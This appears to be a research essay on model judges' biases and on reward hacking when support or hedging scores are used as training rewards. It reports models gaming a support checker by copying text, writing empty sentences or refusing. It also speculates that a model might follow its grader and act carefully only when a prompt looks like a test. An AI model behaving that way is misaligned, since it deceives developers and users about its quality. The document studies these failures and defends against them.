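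The case against clear recommendations is that they can replace people's own judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which an assistant told users what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers, without asking what mattered to them. Users often accepted its judgements and adopted its rules as their own. The advice may also depend on which model someone uses. When given no patient preferences, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 on Basu's five-point scale of aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

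Strong agreement among a crowd is also an unreliable standard. Reddit commenters hear only one side of the story, and van Nuenen found that they agreed most when a post fitted a familiar pattern. For example, posts about controlling behaviour made up 28% of the high-consensus posts but only 8% of all posts.

GRADE's distinction between strong and conditional recommendations is a better rule than always being neutral or always being direct. The assistant should recommend a choice plainly if nearly all informed people would make it, and explain what the choice depends on if many would choose differently. "You could consider seeing a doctor at some point" is far too weak a reply to someone with crushing chest pain, and "You should take it every night" is too strong for advice about magnesium. A scorer that only penalises commands would catch the mistake about magnesium but miss the one about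 chest pain, which is much more dangerous.

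## How wording, length and citations sway model judges

A model judge reads the answer it scores, so the rhetoric it should detect can also sway its score. If confident wording or a row of references raises the score, the judge will be least reliable on the answers that most need checking, those that sound better supported than they are.

Researchers test for this by keeping an answer's content and evidence fixed, changing one surface feature, and measuring how the judge's verdict changes. Putting the magnesium answer into bullet points shouldn't affect its score, but adding "It is definitively established that" should make its overstatement score worse, because the claim is now stronger and the evidence is the same. A biased judge would rate the answer more highly instead.

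### Confident wording and invented references

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave model judges pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with a surface feature that favoured the wrong one. In one set, the wrong answers sounded certain and the right ones sounded doubtful. In another, only the wrong answers cited studies, all of them invented. Each set had 500 pairs. The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer, where guessing would score 50%.

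| Feature favouring the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Extra length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Invented references | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |

Judges made by far the most mistakes when answers contained invented references. The main results don't include accuracy on unaltered answers, so some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with the surface feature. But the sets for confident wording and invented references both came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions. Gemma 4 chose correctly 92.8% of the time on the confident wording set and 51.0% on the invented references set, so the references are the likely cause of the difference.

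*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) lists earlier studies in which judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, and gave higher scores to answers that appealed to authority even when prompted not to. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that a confident tone mostly doesn't sway newer judges on questions they can already answer correctly. Tone may matter more when a judge has to assess an unfamiliar trial. Their test also can't detect a bias towards hesitant answers, because the confident answer was always wrong and a judge that always picked the more hesitant one would score 100%.

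*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) points out that a judge without access to the sources can't tell whether a reference exists or supports the claim. The judge can still react to how the references look. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of cited answers to scientific questions. When one answer's sources were one standard deviation more varied, people were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. Four open models that couldn't see the sources were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to choose it.

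With the same increase in the number of citations, people were 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer and one model judge, Skywork, was 12.8 points less likely, while two other judges showed no clear effect. These are correlations, and answers with more varied sources may be better in ways the analysis didn't measure. The models are also older than the ones Yin and colleagues tested.

A judge's explanation may not reveal what swayed it. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by those labelled as human and then those labelled as AI. They also favoured answers labelled as recent. Their written reasons almost never mentioned the labels.

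### Length, formatting and detail

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't always a bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. The analysis controlled for which model wrote the answer, but longer answers may have ranked higher because they were more complete, which was one of the judging criteria.

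Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from content by padding 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length. An unbiased judge should have called each pair of original and padded answers a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer version, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter version was missing real content, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

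*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, with every bias score below 0.011, but warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or rubrics.

Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. When the same content was presented in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings and bullet points, four of the five judges strongly favoured markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In Yin and colleagues' tests, however, formatting rarely made up for a wrong answer. Formatting seems to matter most when two answers otherwise differ little. That is a concern for judging overstatement, where the difference can be as small as "may improve" against "improves".

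Detail can mislead judges as well. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images. Their accuracy was over 65% when the more informative answer was usually right, but fell to just above chance when that answer was wrong half the time. Similarly, a fluent explanation of how magnesium affects the brain could make the advice to take it look better supported than it is.

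### Text from the judge's own family

A judge may also favour text written by the same model or a related one. A simple count of how often it chooses its own answers can't show this, because those answers may really be better. Ansari and colleagues instead compare different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

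If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the score is +2. The average score was +1.22 places out of eight, and all eight judges scored above zero. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, at +2.94, compared with +0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and +0.32 for Qwen3.8 27B. Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges also ranked them highly.

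The judges weren't told who had written the answers. When they were shown the names, self-preference fell by only 0.09 places. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so it isn't known whether a model's own ranking or the other judges' ranking was more accurate.

Familiarity with the text may explain part of the effect. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open models and never gave a judge its own writing. Answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges. Same-family text was also more predictable to judges, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove predictability was the cause.

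*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference with writing style removed. Ten models each chose story elements from a fixed list, then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Self-preference was close to zero after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another language model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whichever model had made it. Hiding authorship is therefore sensible, though it does little to reduce judges' preference for familiar writing.

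Some apparent self-preference may just be error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer, but might be just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer. Self-preference is how much more likely the judge is to choose its own.

### How judges weigh confidence and support

In *JudgeProfile* (2026), Cao, Liu and colleagues examined why judges choose different winners. They gave 21 judges about 50,000 pairs of answers and asked which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 qualities. They then estimated each quality's weight in a judge's overall choices. In the table, a weight of 1 is the average across all the qualities. The last column covers pairs of judges that chose different winners.

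| Quality | Weight, ignoring direction | Agreement on which answer had more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 3.94 | 66% |
| Calibration | 1.94 | 62% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 84% |
| Groundedness | 0.82 | 80% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 89% |
| Use of evidence | 0.54 | 93% |

Confidence and groundedness had almost the same weight. The weights don't show whether a quality helped or hurt an answer, so judges may not always have rewarded confidence. Groundedness also overlaps with qualities such as factual accuracy, which have their own weights.

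Judges usually agreed on which answer hedged more, but they agreed little more often than chance on which was better calibrated, the quality closest to freedom from overstatement. They saw only the question and the answers, so they often had no evidence to check the wording against.

Even these figures make the judges look better than they are, because they include only cases where both judges gave the same verdict after the answers swapped places. Across all the qualities, 19 of the judges agreed 86% of the time under this rule when they had chosen different winners. Based on the first verdict alone, they agreed 70% of the time.

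### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Scores are reliable when different raters, or the same rater on different occasions, give similar scores, but they are valid only if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Three judges that all give higher scores to long answers with many references could agree on almost every answer about magnesium and still make the same mistakes.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* used three model judges, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The judges' ratings of how comprehensive the reasoning was agreed more with each other than with those of three law students, so the paper calls the judges reliable but not a valid substitute for people. Agreement between the judges also varied by criterion, with an alpha of just 0.08 on conciseness.

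The students' disagreement limits how closely any judge's ratings could correlate with their average. Their alpha was 0.09, so a standard formula puts the reliability of their average rating at 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. The expected correlation for a perfect judge is at most the square root of that, about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks better compared with this maximum, but Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. The calculation is rough because the students' ratings were bunched closely together.

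The judges did rank three ways of prompting the legal model in the same order as the students. These judges, like some citation checkers, may therefore be more valid for comparing systems than for scoring single answers.

A judge can also pass a bias test and still be inaccurate. All 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* had little length bias, but on a set of hard comparisons GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 averaged a kappa of 0.467, compared with 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6.

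### Remedies

Researchers can limit these biases by showing the judge only a claim and the retrieved passage, as Onweller and colleagues do. The judge can then compare the reference's content with the claim without being influenced by the rest of the answer. Researchers could measure how much bias this removes by running the same judge with and without the surrounding answer. The approach doesn't work for deciding whether several reasons justify a conclusion, because the judge then needs the whole argument.

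A program can also strip out headings, bold text and bullet points before the judge sees an answer. It should keep hedges and boosters, since removing them would hide overstatement. The influence of length is harder to remove. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adjusted scores for length using answers that two models had written at different lengths on request. According to the paper, this doesn't eliminate the influence of length. Its estimate of that influence also includes the effect of changes in content.

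Warning a judge about a specific bias helped most with invented references. In tests by Yin and colleagues, the warning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Asking the judges to critique their own verdicts raised accuracy less, to 84.4% and 65.6%. The critiques often identified the reference as fake and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant. For length bias, the critique worked better, raising Gemma 4's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%, while the warning lowered it slightly.

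These gains may not carry over to real answers. Every answer with added references was wrong, so a judge that learned to distrust all references would appear to have improved. Warning judges can also have little effect. When Hou and colleagues told their four judges not to favour longer answers, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

Rubrics, which give a judge separate criteria, have had mixed results. Self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study was +1.22 with five criteria and +1.26 without them, though the judges could ignore the criteria when ranking. Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and judged each pair in both orders. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. The test didn't measure the rubric's effect separately.

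Mixing judges from different companies reduces the effect of self-preference. In a panel of eight, one judge's self-preference of 1.22 places shifts an answer's average rank by only about 0.15. But Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. A mixed panel also can't cancel a bias its members share, such as the preference for markdown.

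Human labels can correct a shared bias if the labels measure the right thing. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's ratings of separate qualities and used labelled examples to learn new weights for combining them. With 256 labels from each dataset, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points for the four judges tested. With only 32, two of the four became slightly less accurate. For three judges, learned weights beat a rubric that used the same six qualities, and for the fourth the two methods roughly tied.

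However, a tuned judge also reproduces any bias in its labels. In one dataset labeled by AI, the wordier answer was preferred 79% of the time, while in another it was preferred only 27% of the time. A judge tuned on the first would probably learn to reward padding. A judge meant to detect overstatement needs labels from people who have read the sources, and its training examples should include confident claims that the evidence fully supports.

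## What happens when support and hedging scores are used as training rewards

Developers can use a support score to train a model as well as to test one, usually through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and the training software makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards whatever scores well, even if the developer didn't intend it.

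Training can amplify a judge's flaw that hardly matters in a test. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to answers with headings, its comparison of two assistants will be slightly unfair. But when a developer trains a model on those scores, each round makes headings a little more likely, and the model may end up putting them everywhere. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a score that tracks quality stops doing so once a model is trained to raise it.

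### Why copying raises a support score

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in answers based on sources. The researchers gave models questions and a few passages of text. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the passages supported, according to a checker. They called a sentence copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that appeared verbatim in the passages, and authored otherwise.

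Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. The passages support a share s_c of the copied sentences and a share s_a of the authored ones. If ρ is the copied share, n_c/n, the reward is:

R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones, R rises with ρ even when s_a stays the same. The model can then increase its reward by copying more, without getting better at writing its own sentences.

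In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the errors, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The shares without an error are therefore s_a = 0.878 for authored sentences and s_c = 0.981 for copied ones.

| Copied share | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.878 + 0.2 × 0.103 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.878 + 0.8 × 0.103 | 0.96 |

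Copying has some value for readers, who would see about 4 unsupported sentences in every 100 instead of 10. Pham and colleagues accept that a plain support reward suits applications that need word-for-word quotation. But an assistant usually has to combine sources and answer the question it was asked. A copied sentence also repeats any exaggeration in its source.

The reward favoured copying even before training began. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of eight answers from each original model, the picked answers contained more copying than average for every model and every set of questions.

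### What the models learned

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on one set of questions. "Empty sentences" are ones the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Their column gives their share of the authored sentences that passed the checker. The last column gives the share of known correct answers that appeared in the model's text.

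| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

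With the support reward alone, the score was almost perfect, but the responses shrank to about a fifth of their original length and left out many of the correct answers. In 81% of the responses, the model wrote no sentences of its own. Llama-3.1-8B found an even easier way to earn the reward. Its most common sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned it a reward of 99.8%, but its responses included only 0.5% of the correct answers.

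Each penalty reduced copying but made something else worse. The first penalises a model for drifting away from how it originally wrote. In theory, training with this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(R/β), apart from a constant, where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Pham and colleagues used a β of 0.04. With that value, if two answers start out equally likely and one gets 0.06 more reward because it copies more, it ends up about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as likely as the other. A stronger penalty would shrink this effect, but also any real improvement. In practice, the penalty kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and empty sentences became more common.

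The second penalty subtracts points for copying. The researchers set it just high enough that a copied sentence would earn no more than one the model wrote itself. The model then declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. A refusal contains almost no copied text and little for the checker to reject.

Training on pairs of answers, with the better-supported one marked as preferred, also raised the share of copied words from 38.8% to 53.4%. The share still rose to 44.9% when the two answers in each pair had similar amounts of copying.

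### Scoring sentences instead of whole answers

Part of the problem comes from how training uses the reward. Pham and colleagues used GRPO, a common method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. GRPO then uses that one comparison to make every word in the answer more or less likely, so copied sentences in high-scoring answers become more likely and good sentences in low-scoring answers become less likely.

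Suppose one answer has two supported sentences that the model wrote itself and one copied sentence, so its reward is 1. Another has two supported sentences that the model wrote itself and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. The researchers' alternative scores each sentence separately and compares it with all the sentences in the group. The table shows the push each sentence gets, in standard deviations from the group average, assuming the checker is certain of every verdict.

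| Sentences | Scoring whole answers | Scoring sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Two supported, in the first answer | +1 | +0.7 |
| One copied, in the first answer | +1 | −1.4 |
| Two supported, in the second answer | −1 | +0.7 |
| One unsupported, in the second answer | −1 | −1.4 |

In real answers, whole-answer scoring also barely distinguished copied sentences from supported, informative ones that the models had written themselves. Among the sentences that training on these scores would make more or less likely, it would make 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the supported, informative ones more likely.

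Under the new method, called authored-sentence credit, a sentence earns nothing if it is copied, if it is empty or if the passages don't support it. Other sentences earn more when the checker is more confident:

credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5)

Here p is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence, and the credit is zero if p is 0.5 or less. A sentence with a p of 0.6 earns 0.26, and one with a p of 0.9 earns 0.85. When the researchers instead gave full credit to every sentence with a p above 0.5, Qwen3.5-9B made more errors on each of the five sets of questions.

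Authored-sentence credit was tested on four small models and five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. In the median case, the error rate in the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of those sentences that were supported rose by 46%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average error rate fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, while answers became longer and refusals almost disappeared. These error rates come from a model judge, but people found a similar improvement in Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions, judging 24.8% of the trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the original.

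Models trained this way scored 90.6% on the original reward, compared with 92.7% for models trained on it directly with the drift penalty. Two model judges rated the new method's answers about as highly as the original models' answers, but rated the directly trained models' answers worse. In a blind comparison of 75 pairs, people preferred the new method's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

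The method has gaps that matter for overstatement. It catches only word-for-word copying, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. It gives no credit for declining to answer, and the trained models answered some questions that the passages didn't cover. And if the checker accepted one small trial as enough support for "Magnesium improves sleep", that sentence would get full credit.

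### How accuracy rewards change the length of answers

A reward for factual precision can teach a model to say less. A model can get perfect precision by stating one fact it is sure of, but if it states 50 facts, it will probably get some of them wrong.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* adds two terms to counter this. If an answer has T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is:

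reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

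| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

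Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce detail here. The "+ 1" in the formula may explain why, since it gives a score of only 1/2 to an answer with one correct claim and 30/31 to an answer with 30. Instead, the models went off topic. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Adding the reward for detail to the reward for precision raised precision from 69.7% to 74.5%, but the number of unsupported claims stayed at about ten. Precision rose because the model added true but less relevant statements. Only the reward for relevance made the answers more useful than the original model's, and a high weight on detail cancelled that gain. Nobody checked these results by hand, and the test of precision used a version of the same program that supplied the reward.

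*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) shows the trade-off between errors and omissions in image captions. A model judge compared each caption with a reference caption, checked the differences against the image, and counted errors by severity. When the researchers replaced equal penalties with much heavier ones for serious errors, false details fell from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption, but missing facts rose from 0.49 to 0.92. Rewarding each caption with a single overall score made captions much shorter, so they contained fewer false details but left out more.

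Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, train a model by imitation instead of with a reward. They take the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, check each step against web evidence, and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to remove or soften anything from an unreliable step. They train the model on these examples, including the labels. The model can still learn the checker's mistakes, but it isn't rewarded for finding new answers that the checker will accept.

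Llama-3.1-8B's score, which combines precision with the number of supported claims, rose from 61.5 to 71.8. But answers became 56% to 63% shorter for the three Qwen models whose length the researchers measured. They say the answers were no less informative overall, but their score gives no extra credit for supported claims beyond an expected number. An answer that started with twice that number could lose half its supported claims without any penalty.

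### Rewards that encourage too much or too little hedging

A model can avoid a penalty that applies only to overstatement by hedging everything, and a penalty on hedges by never hedging. Suppose a program uses GRADE's four levels of wording, and the evidence that magnesium noticeably improves sleep in older people with insomnia is level 2 (low certainty). The table shows the penalty for each wording under three possible rules.

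| Wording | Level | Penalty for overstatement only | Penalty for hedging only | Penalty for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is very uncertain whether it helps noticeably | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| It may help noticeably | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| It probably helps noticeably | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It helps noticeably | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Under the first rule, the two weakest wordings tie if the evidence grader is always right. If the grader sometimes rates the evidence too low, "very uncertain" becomes the safest choice, and a model that learned this would use that wording for every claim. The second rule always favours the boldest wording. Only the third rule favours "may", the wording that matches the evidence, and it works only if the grader is right about the evidence most of the time.

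*ClaimDiff-RL* includes a safeguard against excessive hedging. Its program counts words and phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell". Each caption gets one free hedge per 90 words, rounded down, and the program discounts the reward for any extra ones:

new reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × extra hedges)

A 200-word caption can contain two hedges without penalty. If it contains seven, the five extra hedges reduce its reward to 61% of what it would have been. The trained model used 1.75 hedges per 100 words without this discount and 0.89 with it. The numbers of false details and missing facts per caption barely changed. On a larger set of images, however, captions from the model trained without the discount had 0.52 more errors than the reference captions, and captions from the model trained with it had 0.68 more, so the discount may have slightly increased errors.

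This works reasonably well for captions because a photograph usually shows whether an awning is red. Medical evidence is often much less clear, and the discount doesn't adjust for that. The careful magnesium answer from the section on recommendations has fewer than 90 words, so it gets no free hedges. It contains at least two phrases on the list, "may be" and "about", and would lose at least 18% of its reward. The original, overstated answer contains no hedges and would lose nothing. For answers like these, the number of free hedges should depend on how uncertain the evidence is.

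Training can also encourage hedging by accident. Developers often score answers with a reward model, which is a language model trained on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. It outputs a single number for each answer. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a study of harmful advice, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained a control reward model to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers. The more polite answers also happened to contain 37% more hedges and be 29% longer.

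The researchers then tested the reward model on 799 pairs of answers giving advice in eight areas, from health to home safety. The rank correlation between the difference in hedges and the difference in reward rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 afterwards. That is still weak, and the result comes from one training run. The polite answers also tended to be less specific, so the reward model may have learned to favour vague wording in general. The researchers didn't test whether an assistant trained with this reward model would hedge more, but a developer who rewards politeness should check.

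### Why honest probabilities earn the best expected score

If a model states its confidence as a number, a developer can remove the incentive to exaggerate or hedge by using a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Suppose a model believes a claim has a probability p of being true, and states q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so the expected penalty is:

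p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model can't change the second term by stating a different number. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest answer always has the lowest expected penalty.

Some rules that look sensible lack this property. Suppose the penalty is the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Stating 100% gives only 0.30, so this rule rewards overstating confidence.

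Proper scoring rules work well when the question is fixed, the model answers with a number, and someone later learns the outcome. The EDB-Bio benchmark, which Igoe and colleagues used to train Ibis0, meets all three conditions, but ordinary prose usually meets none.

When a model chooses its own claims, it can lower its penalty by choosing easy ones. Even if it reports the true probability p that a claim is correct, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a claim with a 70% chance of being true and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. "Magnesium is a mineral" would therefore have a lower expected penalty than a useful but less certain claim about sleep. Pham and colleagues' models similarly filled their answers with empty sentences.

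A program also has to convert the wording of a claim into a probability before scoring it. The scoring rule therefore trains the model to express its confidence accurately only under the program's interpretation of the words, which may differ from readers' interpretation. If the program converts "may improve sleep" to 70% and most readers take it to mean 50%, a model that assigns the claim a 70% probability will learn to write "may" and will sound too doubtful to its readers.

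Often nobody knows whether a claim is true, so a developer scores the model's stated confidence against a checker's verdict instead. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and the checker accepts 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The chance that it accepts this claim is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%. A model trained to minimise its penalty would state 65%, an honest prediction of the verdict that understates the chance that the claim is true. Advice is even harder to score, because a statement like "You should take it every night" depends partly on values and no outcome could settle it.

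### When a model learns to follow its grader

A model can exploit a checker without representing that the checker exists. For example, copied sentences became more common because they scored well. Training might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then doing it.

This would be hard to spot because a grader usually rewards what users or developers want, so a model's behaviour doesn't show which of them it is following. One possible test is to teach a model that its grader prefers one kind of answer and its users prefer another, then see which kind it gives. Repeating the test on versions saved at different stages of training would show whether the tendency to follow the grader grows.

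If training on a support score did have this effect, an assistant might, for example, learn that its grader reads only sentences with citations and put its boldest claims in the others. It might also write carefully when a prompt looks like a test and less carefully in ordinary conversations.

### Safeguards

The most common precaution is to test the trained model with a held-out checker, one not used in training. This catches a model that has learned the quirks of a single checker, but different checkers often share weaknesses. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the plain support reward, the share of the model's own sentences that a held-out checker approved rose from 82.5% to 96.1%. A developer who looked only at that figure would have concluded that training had worked. But the length of the answers, the amount of copying and the missing correct answers, none of which were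 part of the reward, made the problem obvious.

Developers should therefore measure, throughout training, how much a model uses the easiest ways to raise its score. For a support score, these include copying, refusing, writing less and stating the obvious. For an overstatement score, they include hedging everything and leaving out conclusions. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, answers became shorter within the first quarter of training. *ClaimDiff-RL* used the version of each model from step 200 because results got worse after that.

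If a reward has a cut-off, a developer can check whether a model has learned to stay just under it by moving the cut-off and scoring the same answers again. Pham and colleagues counted a sentence as copied when at least half its words came from the passages, so a model could have learned to copy just under half. When they lowered the cut-off to 40%, the trained models still copied less than the original models.

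A reward also needs a sensible value for answers with nothing to judge. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives a caption a neutral score if the judge finds no differences from the reference, because a perfect score would encourage short, vague captions. An assistant's answer with no checkable claims should similarly get a neutral score.

People should also label a random sample of answers from before and after training, with access to the sources but without knowing which model wrote each answer. The sample should include questions that the sources can't answer, where the model should say so, and questions with strong evidence, where it should state the conclusion plainly. A model that has learned to hedge or refuse will do well on the first group and badly on the second, and one that has learned to sound confident will do the reverse.
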